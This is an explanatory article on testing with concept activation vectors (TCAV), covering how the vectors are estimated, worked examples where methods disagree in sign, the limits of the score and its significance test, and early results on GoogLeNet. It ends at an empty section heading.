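# TCAV and Automatically Discovered Concepts: Testing Whether Neural Networks Respond to Human Concepts

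## What concept-based explanation is

Concept-based explanation is a family of methods for describing what a neural network responds to in terms people already use, such as stripes, wheels or the colour of a bird's wing. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network gives the right output on most of its training examples. Reading the weights gives little idea of why a network labels one photograph "zebra" and another "horse". A popular way to explain such a decision is to score individual pixels by how much they influence the label. Concept-based methods use a larger unit, the *concept*, which is a property that a person can recognise across many inputs and define by collecting examples of it.

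*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), one of the most widely used concept-based explanation methods. A user who wants to know whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier collects pictures of striped things, and TCAV measures how consistently the network's zebra score rises when its activations move in the direction of stripes. The method uses only a few standard machine learning tools.

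### From pixels to a predicted class

A digital image is an array of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each number in a grayscale image runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. An image classifier takes this list and returns one class from a fixed set.

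The network's layers lie between its input and its output. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, forms many weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one image is the image's *activation* at that layer. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. In the same way, a list of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so each layer represents every image as a point. Nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions, but distance, angle and direction keep their ordinary definitions in it.

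The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a *logit*. For example, the network studied in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) turned a photograph into 1,000 logits, one for each class in a large image-recognition contest. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 3 for zebra, 1 for horse and 0 for cow become probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent, so the network predicts "zebra".

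Explanation methods usually work with the logit rather than the probability. If the horse logit in this example fell from 1 to −1, the probability of zebra would rise to about 94 per cent, even though the zebra logit stayed the same. Simonyan and his co-authors used logits so that their analysis would concern the class in question and not its competitors.

To study a layer, researchers split the network there. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) write the network as *f* = *g* ∘ *h*, where *h* maps the image to its activation at that layer and *g* maps the activation to the output. Researchers can then look for a concept among the activations and measure how it affects the output of *g*.

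### Gradients and linear classifiers

A *gradient* lists how fast a score changes as each number it depends on rises slightly. If raising one pixel value by 0.01, with all else fixed, raises the zebra logit by 0.03, the rate of change for that pixel is 3. The gradient contains one such rate for every pixel. A computer calculates all of them in one backward pass through the network, using the same procedure as in training.

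If a score is a weighted sum of its inputs, its gradient is the list of weights and is the same everywhere. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, so its gradient changes from image to image and describes the network well only for images very close to the one where it was computed. The gradient can also be taken with respect to an activation instead of the pixels. It then gives the rate at which the score changes when the whole activation, rather than a single number in it, moves slightly in a chosen direction. To calculate this rate, one multiplies the gradient and the direction entry by entry and adds up the products. With a gradient of (2, −1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the rate is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the score rises.

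A *linear classifier* sorts points into two groups with a flat boundary. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and assigns the point to one group if the total is positive and to the other if it is negative. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. For example, with weights of 3 and 4 and a constant of −12, the boundary is the line 3*a* + 4*b* = 12. A step in the direction (4, −3) is parallel to this line and leaves the total unchanged. A step in the direction (3, 4) is perpendicular to the line and raises the total more than any other step of the same length.

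The weights of a linear classifier form an arrow perpendicular to its boundary. If the classifier separates activations for striped pictures from activations for random pictures, the arrow points from less striped to more striped. Kim and colleagues call this arrow a concept activation vector. A closely related tool, the *linear probe*, is a linear model trained on activations to predict whether, or how strongly, a property is present in the input.

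### Saliency maps, and explanations of one image or of a class

Concept methods set out to improve on the *saliency map*, which scores the individual pixels of an image. Simonyan and colleagues make one by computing the gradient of a class score with respect to the image and keeping the largest absolute value among the three colour channels at each pixel. In the resulting picture, bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. The procedure needs no labels beyond those used to train the classifier. The maps do contain real information about where an object is. When the group used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest, its error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had trained on the localisation task itself.

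Kim and colleagues named two limits of saliency maps. First, each map covers a single picture, so a person who wants a conclusion about a class has to look through many maps and judge by eye. In their example, the ears are brighter on one cat photograph's map than on another's, which doesn't show how much ears matter to the class "cat". Second, the user cannot choose which concept to test. A bright patch on a zebra's flank could mean that the network responds to stripes, to strong contrast or to the outline of the body, and the map does not show which. The group also cited work in which networks with randomised weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks. In its own test, people who read saliency maps did little better than chance at telling which cue a network relied on.

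A *local* explanation holds for one input and perhaps its near neighbours, whereas a *global* explanation describes the network's behaviour over a whole class or dataset. Local explanations of two images from the same class can contradict each other, which Kim and colleagues saw as a reason to prefer a global measure. However, a single figure for a class does not show which images the network treats differently from the rest. The distinction also does not fully separate concept methods from pixel methods, because TCAV is built from a local quantity. This quantity, *conceptual sensitivity*, is the rate at which a class logit changes as one image's activation moves along a concept's direction. TCAV becomes global only by calculating the fraction of a class's images for which this sensitivity is positive.

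All these methods explain a trained network without changing it, which the literature calls *post-hoc* explanation. The alternative is to build concepts into the network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines a model that first predicts a set of concepts specified by people, such as bone spurs in a knee x-ray, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. A radiologist can correct a predicted concept and see how the answer changes, but the builders need concept labels for the training data and have to train the network to use these concepts.

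### The assumption that concepts are directions

TCAV and many related methods assume that human concepts often correspond to directions in activation space. If this holds for stripes, making a picture more striped moves its activation in roughly the same direction whatever else the picture contains. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. It is an empirical assumption that the definition of a neural network does not guarantee.

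There is some reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. Layers compute mostly with weighted sums, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a network can manipulate a feature with little distortion if the feature lies along a direction. But the same paper judges it almost certainly false that *all* features are directions of this kind in the transformer networks behind current language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including language models that represent the days of the week on a circle.

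The survey's main argument is that nobody can settle whether the hypothesis is true in general, because the answer depends on the model, the layer, the feature and the data. The choice of feature mattered greatly in one of its cases, where researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes trained to distinguish black stones from white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but those trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99 per cent. The network contained the information about the board all along, in slightly different terms from those the researchers first tried, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

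Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a feature can be read off an activation from the claim that the later layers use it. A successful probe supports only the first claim. TCAV goes one step further by measuring how the logit responds to movement along the direction, but this doesn't show whether the direction represents only the concept.

Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on a standard image classifier for bird species. The probes got 9.3 per cent of bird attributes wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 per cent for networks trained to predict the same attributes. This suggests that human concepts can be harder to recover with a linear probe when a network is trained only to identify species.

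The most direct test comes from *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026), which examined 46 image networks and ten kinds of change, such as from two to three, clean to dirty and young to old. Each change appeared in several unrelated kinds of picture. The change from two to three, for example, appeared in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within one kind of picture, the researchers paired similar images from before and after the change, such as a two and a three, and took the difference between their activations. In 99.1 per cent of 2,530 tests, these differences pointed the same way more than random differences did. But a direction from one kind of picture, such as digits, also fitted another, such as fingers, in only 52.2 per cent of 13,984 tests.

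The average conceals a wide spread:

| Change | Direction carries over to another kind of picture (% of tests) |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3 |
| Young to old | 94.6 |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8 |
| Two to three | 46.9 |
| Dry to wet | 18.3 |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that directions carry over when the visible cue stays the same, as wrinkles do between faces and hands, and fail when it changes. Training also matters. The direction for "two to three" failed to carry over in 8 of 12 pairings of picture kinds in a network trained on class labels, but in none in a CLIP network, which learns by matching images with their captions. These tests covered only each network's final image representation, and directions could do better than random without being closely aligned: for handwritten digits in the label-trained network, the average cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for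 perpendicular ones, was 0.45. A TCAV user who defines "striped" with pictures of fabric gets a direction that is probably meaningful for fabric, but has to check whether it means the same for animals.

### Who supplies the concept

Concepts can come from two sources. The first is a person, who chooses *concept examples* that show the concept and *comparison examples*, which are often random images. The classifier has to tell the two sets apart. The person can ask about anything that pictures can illustrate, including properties missing from the network's training labels, but the analysis will not find a concept that nobody thought to ask about.

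On the second route, an algorithm proposes the concepts by searching the activations for recurring patterns. A person then looks at images that show each pattern and tries to name it. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), for example, cuts images into segments and groups those with similar activations. Other methods use *factorisation*, which writes many activations as combinations of a few shared directions. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) explains that the first route requires labelled data for the human concept, whereas the second finds concepts that are relevant to the model but that people may be unable to interpret.

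### The vocabulary of agents

Besides classifying single inputs, neural networks can control *agents*, programs that act repeatedly in an environment such as a game. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, such as points in a game. At each step, the agent is in some *state*, such as a board position, and takes an action that leads to another state. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The *action value*, or Q-value, is the expected total future reward after taking a given action in a given state, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the agent passes through and actions it takes, such as one complete game.

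## How a concept activation vector is learned from examples

To learn a concept activation vector (CAV) for stripes, a user runs striped pictures and comparison pictures through the trained network and records each picture's activations at one chosen layer. The user then fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The CAV is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1.

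### Examples, activations and the held-out check

The concept examples can come from anywhere. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, which was enough to show that "arms" mattered more to the class than the other concepts they tried. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) varied the number of examples on three image networks and recommended at least 60 per concept. Comparison examples are easier to collect, because random images from the network's training data usually work.

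Many image networks produce a grid of numbers at each layer, with several channels at each position. The user flattens this grid into a single list, so each picture becomes one point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Near the end of ResNet50, a widely used image network, the list has 100,352 entries. With only 60 concept pictures and 60 comparison pictures, a flat boundary can nearly always separate the two sets, even if the pictures were split at random. Perfect accuracy on the training pictures is therefore no evidence that the network represents stripes, and Kim and colleagues warn that a randomly chosen set of images also yields a CAV.

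The usual safeguard is to test the classifier on pictures that it did not train on. If half of the test pictures are examples of the concept, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Kim and colleagues used a test set one third the size of the training set. They found that classifiers for colours were highly accurate at every layer of a network, while those for objects and people were more accurate in the later layers. Accuracy also varies with the subject matter. In tests by Schmalwasser and colleagues, classifiers for visual patterns such as "striped" averaged between 81 and 93 per cent in seven networks trained on everyday photographs, but classifiers for radiological findings in a chest x-ray network averaged only about 71 per cent.

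A high score on held-out pictures means that the direction also separates new pictures of the concept from other pictures, provided they come from the same source. The classifier may still rely on something that accompanies the concept in that source, such as grass behind every striped animal.

### Relative CAVs

The comparison set can consist of examples of a second concept instead of random pictures. Kim and colleagues call the result a *relative CAV* and recommend it for related concepts such as brown hair and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs tend to point in similar directions. A classifier trained on pictures of brown-haired and black-haired people learns what distinguishes the two. With three textures, the user can compare striped pictures with a combined set of dotted and meshed ones.

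Let *m*(brown), *m*(black) and *m*(random) be the average activations of three sets of pictures. One way to estimate an ordinary CAV is to subtract *m*(random) from the concept's average. Subtracting the CAV for black hair from the CAV for brown hair then gives *m*(brown) − *m*(black), and whatever the two sets have in common, such as the presence of a head, cancels. The result is meaningful only as a comparison. If a class score falls along the direction from black to brown, brown hair may lower the score, or both colours may raise it and black hair may raise it more.

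### Two visual checks

Kim and colleagues checked in two ways whether a CAV matched the intended concept. The simpler check sorts pictures that weren't used to train the CAV by the cosine between their activations and the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the example pictures of chief executives contained suits and ties. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties. The check is useful because it can reveal when a CAV has picked up a feature of the example pictures that isn't part of the intended concept, as with the pinstripes.

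For the other check, which the researchers call *empirical deep dream*, they started from a random image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to move its activation further along the CAV. The CAVs for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies produced patterns that the researchers recognised as those concepts. Both checks rely on human judgement, and neither measures how much of the vector belongs to the concept, so a vector that produces a corgi-like pattern could also contain a good deal of something else.

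### Ways to calculate the direction

Different linear classifiers separate the same points with different boundaries. Each example has an activation *a* and a label *t*, which is +1 for a concept example and −1 for a comparison example. The classifier's total is *s* = *w* · *a* + *b*, where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. In the table, *m*₊ is the average activation of the concept examples, *m*₋ that of the comparison examples and *m* that of all examples.

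| Method | Direction, before scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine (SVM) | the *w* that minimises the average of max(0, 1 − *ts*) plus λ‖*w*‖ |
| Logistic regression | the *w* that maximises the sum of log σ(*ts*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) |
| Difference of means | *m*₊ − *m*₋ |
| FastCAV | *m*₊ − *m* |
| Pattern-based CAV | cov(*a*, *t*) / var(*t*) |

The SVM penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and ignores the rest. The term λ‖*w*‖ discourages long weight vectors, and the user chooses its strength λ. Logistic regression turns the total into a probability and chooses weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a similar penalty on the weights. Both methods require a step-by-step search for the best weights, while the other three need only averages.

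FastCAV always gives the same direction as the difference of means. If *p* is the share of concept examples, the overall average is *m* = *p* *m*₊ + (1 − *p*) *m*₋, so *m*₊ − *m* = (1 − *p*)(*m*₊ − *m*₋). The factor (1 − *p*) changes only the vector's length, and the final scaling removes that difference.

The pattern-based CAV comes from Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*. They reverse the classifier's task: instead of predicting the label from the activation, they predict each number in the activation from the label. Ordinary linear regression gives the slope cov(*a*, *t*)/var(*t*) for each number, and the list of slopes is the vector. For yes/no labels this again equals the difference of means. The algebra is easiest with labels 1 and 0:

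- The average of *a* times *t* is *p* *m*₊, because the comparison examples contribute nothing.
- The average of *a* times the average of *t* is *p*(*p* *m*₊ + (1 − *p*) *m*₋).
- The covariance is the first quantity minus the second, which is *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₊ − *m*₋).
- The variance of *t* is *p*(1 − *p*), so the slope is *m*₊ − *m*₋.

Using labels of +1 and −1 halves the slope but doesn't change its direction. So for yes/no concepts, two research groups, one looking for speed and the other for accuracy, arrived at the same vector. Regression can also use graded labels, such as the degree of brightness, where the examples don't divide into two sets to average.

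Schmalwasser and colleagues found that FastCAV was on average 46 times faster than an SVM, and up to 64 times faster. At the ResNet50 layer with 100,352 entries, FastCAV computed one CAV in 0.3 seconds, while the SVM took 13.8. In a smaller comparison that included more methods, FastCAV averaged 0.016 seconds on ResNet50, an SVM 2.9 and logistic regression 8.4. Speed matters because the vector changes with the random pictures chosen for comparison, so analysts usually repeat the procedure with many different sets.

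The faster method let the group follow about 47 visual patterns throughout the training of a ResNet50, computing CAVs against 100 comparison sets after every pass through the training data. The texture "wave" was the easiest to detect in the first of the network's four blocks of layers but ranked 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed among the top patterns in all four.

Overall, averages detected concepts at least as well as the SVM in these tests. FastCAV was more accurate on held-out pictures in 43.6 per cent of cases, the SVM in 36.9 per cent, and they tied in the rest. Their accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points in 2.8 per cent of cases. In one of these, at a late layer of an image transformer, the SVM reached 95 per cent and FastCAV 55 per cent, barely above chance.

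### A worked example in which the sign flips

Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when an SVM and the difference of means should agree. If the activations in each group follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction and no correlation between entries, a classical method called Fisher's linear discriminant gives exactly the difference of means. An SVM gives the Fisher solution for the examples on or inside its margin, which in spaces with many dimensions is most of them. The researchers call these assumptions strong and expect them to fail in practice, and correlated noise alone is enough to violate them.

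For example, a layer might have only two units, so its activation has two entries. Unit 1 carries the concept, stripes, plus some noise, such as the brightness of the picture. Unit 2 carries only that noise. Stripes add 1 to unit 1.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stripes, noise −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| No stripes, noise +2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Stripes, noise −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
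| Stripes, noise +2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

No threshold on unit 1 separates the striped pictures from the others, because the noise is larger than the effect of the stripes. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels the noise and separates the two groups perfectly. An SVM therefore finds the direction (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) after scaling to length 1. Unit 2 gets as much weight as unit 1, although it carries no information about stripes by itself.

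The difference of means is instead (1, 0), because the average activation is (1, 0) with stripes and (0, 0) without. Adding stripes to a picture without changing its brightness also moves the activation by (1, 0).

Suppose the network computes its zebra logit as *a*₁ + 2*a*₂, so its gradient is (1, 2) everywhere. Along the SVM's direction, the rate of change is 0.71 × 1 − 0.71 × 2 = −0.71, and along the difference of means it is +1. The difference of means gives the correct sign, since adding stripes raises the logit by exactly 1. A user with the SVM's CAV would wrongly conclude that stripes count against "zebra". Because the gradient is the same for every picture, the TCAV score, which is the share of pictures with a positive rate, would be 0 with the SVM's CAV and 1 with the difference of means.

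The two units in this example have identical noise, which is an extreme case. Pahde and colleagues derived the direction that minimises the noise in a more general case. Suppose the shared noise has variance *s*² and each unit also has independent noise with variance *q*². The best weight for unit 2, relative to a weight of 1 for unit 1, is then −*s*²/(*s*² + *q*²). With the same zebra logit, the rate has the wrong sign when the shared noise has the larger variance, and it is zero when the variances are equal. When the independent noise has the larger variance, both methods agree on the sign.

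The classifier's direction is still better for detecting whether a picture contains stripes, and Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier-based CAVs for that purpose. But TCAV measures how the logit changes when the amount of stripes changes, which requires the direction in which stripes move the activation.

The difference of means removes noise only if the noise is unrelated to the label. If most striped examples are also bright, their average will include brightness, and averaging over more such examples won't remove it.

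### How much the choice matters in real networks

To test whether real networks behave like the example, Pahde and colleagues inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They subtracted each original image's activation from that of the changed image to get a reference direction. The pattern-based CAV was closer to this reference than the SVM's CAV at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on all three datasets they tried, although the SVM separated the two groups better. The comparison somewhat favours the pattern method because the reference is itself a difference between activations, but that difference is also what a TCAV user wants to know about.

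The group then tested TCAV scores on synthetic pictures of birds. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and the other parts varied at random, so a network had to rely on the defining part. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while classifier-based CAVs gave scores closer to it. In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum distance. Since the group measured only the distance from 0.5, a score of 0 counted the same as a score of 1, and a complete reversal like the one in the worked example would have counted as a success.

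Researchers also use CAVs to correct networks, which gives another way to test a CAV's direction. Pahde and colleagues retrained a VGG16 network to make its output less sensitive to the direction of the inserted timestamp. In a saliency-type analysis, the timestamp's share of pixel relevance fell from 62 per cent to 26 per cent with the pattern-based CAV, but only to 55 per cent with the SVM's CAV. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, however, the results of the two methods were within three percentage points of each other.

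In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied several estimators on images, tables, text and combined image-text models, and they remark that the resulting CAVs are "very similar across methods". They cite Schmalwasser and colleagues, and *Concept activation vectors: a unifying view and adversarial attacks* by Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2026), as work in which different methods give similar results under common conditions. However, their study was about stability, and they make the remark among its limitations. They add that their analysis does not determine which method works best in applications.

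In the tests by Schmalwasser and colleagues, the average cosine between FastCAV and SVM vectors was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network, or an angle of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. At the last layers before the output, it fell as low as 0.68 in one network. The two directions in the worked example have a cosine of 0.71, and they give sensitivities with different signs. The signs can differ even when the cosine is higher. Most pairs of directions in a space with 100,000 dimensions are close to perpendicular, so the gradient may be nearly perpendicular to a CAV, and a small turn of the CAV can then change the sign of the sensitivity.

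Using the difference of means instead of the classifier's vector often leaves the conclusions unchanged. When Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated one of the 2018 TCAV analyses with both methods, "polka-dotted" and "striped" mattered more than "zigzagged" for the class "ladybug" either way. For the four top-ranked automatically discovered concepts in each of three classes, the two methods' TCAV scores differed by at most 0.10. These cases involve distinct textures in networks trained on everyday photographs, so they provide little evidence about concepts that share much of their variation with something else. Judging by the worked example, the choice of method is more likely to matter for those concepts. Since the difference of means is quick to compute, an analyst can use both methods and treat any result whose sign depends on the choice as unsettled.

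### When no single direction fits

All these methods assume that one direction can represent the concept, which is not always true. Suppose the concept examples lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the comparison examples at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups. Both averages are (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and has no direction. A curved rule separates the groups perfectly, because the product *a*₁*a*₂ is positive for the concept examples and negative for the comparison examples.

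*Concept activation regions*, which Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed in 2022, replace the direction with a region of activation space. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the method uses a kernel SVM. This classifier measures how similar an activation *a* is to each stored example *a*′, rather than weighting the activation's entries directly. One such measure is exp(−γ‖*a* − *a*′‖²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. The classifier then adds up the similarities with positive or negative weights. Its boundary can curve around clusters, so concept examples may lie in several separate places.

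This flexibility requires more computing time. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the time to compute a concept activation region grows with the square of the number of random examples, while the time for a CAV grows in proportion to that number. With ten times as many examples, a region therefore takes about a hundred times as long, compared with about ten times for a CAV. A region also lacks the single vector that makes a CAV easy to compare with other CAVs or add to an activation.

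*Concept Gradient* (2023), by Bai, Yeh and colleagues, represents the concept with a non-linear function, whose gradient changes from point to point. In the four-point example, the gradient of *a*₁*a*₂ is (*a*₂, *a*₁), which is (1, 1) at one concept example and (−1, −1) at the other. The direction that means "more of the concept" is therefore opposite for two pictures that both show it. An analyst has to train a non-linear model for each concept and then compute a gradient for each picture. A more flexible model can also fit accidents of a small example set more easily, so testing on held-out pictures is more important than it is for a CAV.

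## How the TCAV score is computed and what the first tests showed

Kim and colleagues define *conceptual sensitivity*, the rate at which a class logit changes as an input's activation moves along the CAV, by the formula

*S* = lim(ε → 0) [*g*(*a* + ε*v*) − *g*(*a*)] / ε = ∇*g*(*a*) · *v*

Here *a* is the input's activation at the chosen layer, *v* is the CAV scaled to length 1, and *g* is the part of the network that turns the activation into the class logit.

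The analyst calculates this sensitivity for every available input of the class, such as a few hundred zebra photographs. The *TCAV score* is the share of these inputs whose sensitivity is positive. A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the logit for almost all of the inputs, a score near 0 means that it does so for almost none, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

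### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two units and the network computes its zebra logit as 2*a*₁ − *a*₁*a*₂. The gradient is (2 − *a*₂, −*a*₁), which differs between inputs because the formula contains the product *a*₁*a*₂. With a CAV of (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 0.8(2 − *a*₂) − 0.6*a*₁. The table gives this sensitivity for five zebra pictures, along with the sensitivity for a slightly different CAV, (0.6, 0.8).

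| Activation | Gradient | Sensitivity with CAV (0.8, 0.6) | Sensitivity with CAV (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, −1) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| (1, 2) | (0, −1) | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| (3, 0) | (2, −3) | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.6** | **0.4** |

The two CAVs are only 16 degrees apart, less than the typical angle between FastCAV and SVM vectors for the same concept. Switching from the first to the second flips the sign of the sensitivity for one picture, (1, 1), which moves the score from above 0.5 to below it. The sensitivity of (3, 0) changes by more than twice as much, from −0.2 to −1.2, but the score is unaffected because the sign stays negative. In a real class, too, the score's stability depends on the pictures with sensitivities near zero. Wenkmann and Garreau found that these pictures can keep the score varying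 between runs even after the CAV has stabilized.

### What the score leaves out

The score does not depend on the size of the effect. If every sensitivity in the table were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 0.6. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball classifier, where "grass" and "dimples" could have identical scores even if one contributes far more to the prediction.

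A score of 0.5 is ambiguous for the same reason. The concept may barely affect the class, or it may strongly raise the logit for half the pictures and strongly lower it for the other half. A score of 0 can also be misleading. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a sensitivity of exactly zero doesn't count as positive, so a concept with no effect on any picture gets the same score as one that always lowers the logit.

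Sensitivity also does not measure how much of the concept a picture contains. In the example, the picture at (3, 0) lies farthest along the CAV (0.8, 0.6), yet its sensitivity is negative. Conversely, the logit for a picture of a plain brown horse could rise in the direction of stripes, even though the horse has none.

A high score isn't proof that the concept causes the prediction either. The derivative measures how the logit would change if the activation moved along the CAV, but adding stripes to a photograph may move the activation in a different direction. And according to *ICON decomposition* (2026), a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts.

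### Why the score is often exactly 0 or 1

If everything after the chosen layer is linear, the gradient, and therefore the sensitivity, is the same for every picture. The score for any single CAV is then either 0 or 1, whether the effect is large or tiny.

This situation is common, because many image classifiers compute their logits as weighted sums of the last layer before the output. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) observed that scores become more extreme in layers closer to the output, and they attribute this to the remaining network becoming more linear. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that 95.8 per cent of the scores from the software library Captum were exactly 0 or 1, a pattern that near-linear later layers would also produce.

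*E-TCAV* (2026) proposes using the penultimate layer as a quick substitute for other late layers. If the logits are weighted sums of that layer, the analyst needs only one gradient per class, but the score can only be 0 or 1.

### The significance test

Because even a random set of pictures yields a CAV, Kim and colleagues repeat the analysis, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Testing several hypotheses raises the chance of a false alarm, so they also divide the significance threshold by two (a Bonferroni correction). They discard results that fail the test. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra" but was discarded for this reason.

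With 500 runs, the test can detect very small differences from 0.5. If the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009. The average is more than three standard errors from 0.5, so the concept passes the test easily, although it raises the logit for barely more than half of the pictures.

The TCAV paper describes comparing a concept's scores with the fixed value 0.5, but the published code compares them with the scores of random CAVs, which come from random pictures alone. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original researchers confirmed this. Random CAVs are the more sensible reference, since using them doesn't assume that meaningless directions average 0.5. But this has little effect on a more serious problem, which a simple case can illustrate.

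Suppose everything after the layer is linear, and someone picks 60 pictures at random and calls them a concept. Each run compares this fixed set with 60 new random pictures, using the difference of means. The run scores 1 if the fixed set's average lies further along the gradient than the new set's average, and 0 otherwise. By chance, the fixed set's average might lie one standard error further along the gradient than the average of all pictures. It would then lie further along than about 84 per cent of the new sets' averages, so the mean score over many runs would be about 0.84. After 500 runs the standard error of that mean is about 0.016, so the meaningless concept passes the significance test against 0.5 with a t-value of about 21.

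About 90 per cent of meaningless concepts would count as significant. The long-run average scores for all possible fixed sets of concept pictures are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test usually treats an average more than 0.05 away from 0.5 as significant. A t-test against the scores of random CAVs would also find most of these concepts significant, because those scores would average about 0.5 here. The 500 runs vary only the comparison pictures, so they cannot show whether a result comes from a chance choice of concept pictures.

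Pfau and colleagues found false alarms of this kind in a real network. They tested GoogLeNet for two effects that seemed unlikely: texture on the class "great white shark" and colour on the class "apron". Every result was significant under TCAV's t-test at every layer they tried. They recommend a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the example pictures, trains new CAVs on the shuffled labels and counts how often their scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real CAV's. For the shark, the permutation test lowered TCAV's false-alarm rate from 100 to 60 per cent. Combining it with a different sensitivity measure lowered the rate to 13 per cent, and to zero after correction for multiple tests. It isn't certain that GoogLeNet makes no use of texture when it recognises sharks, so some of these apparent false alarms may have been real effects.

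A drawback of the permutation test is that no concept can pass it if the later layers are fully linear, even a concept the network uses. In that case, every shuffled CAV scores 0 or 1, which is as far from 0.5 as a score can be.

Schrouff and colleagues ran a synthetic test with firmer ground truth. They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in pictures where the bars were randomly red or green. The network classified every test picture correctly, and colour could not have helped it. Yet TCAV found a significant effect of colour at two of the network's three layers. The sensitivities were smaller for colour than for orientation, but the TCAV score ignores that difference. So a significant score means that the sign of the effect is consistent across runs, and gives little reason to believe that the concept matters to the prediction.

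### The 2018 tests on standard image networks

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to every layer of GoogLeNet and to the last three layers of a related network, Inception V3. They used concepts such as colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which was a class label of the networks. Many results matched common sense. Red was relevant to fire engines, stripes to zebras and Siberian huskies to dogsleds. Other results pointed to biases in the training pictures. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group to the class "ping-pong ball".

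The tests have no ground truth, because nobody had independently measured what these networks used. A result that matches common sense shows that the method can give sensible answers, but the network might have recognised zebras in some other way. The finding that arms matter for "dumbbell" has somewhat better support, because earlier researchers had generated pictures that strongly activated a dumbbell neuron, and these showed an arm holding the weight. The ping-pong result also agreed with an earlier study that used a different approach. However, each check covers only one class, and the researchers already knew what to expect for it.

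The scores also came from relative CAVs, so "striped" means striped as opposed to the other textures in the comparison. The group reports that the race concept gave a stronger signal for "ping-pong ball" in layers closer to the output, whereas texture influenced the zebra score in earlier layers. The stronger race signal may instead have arisen because, as Pfau and colleagues explain, scores tend to move towards 0 or 1 near the output even if the concept's influence doesn't grow.

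### The caption experiment

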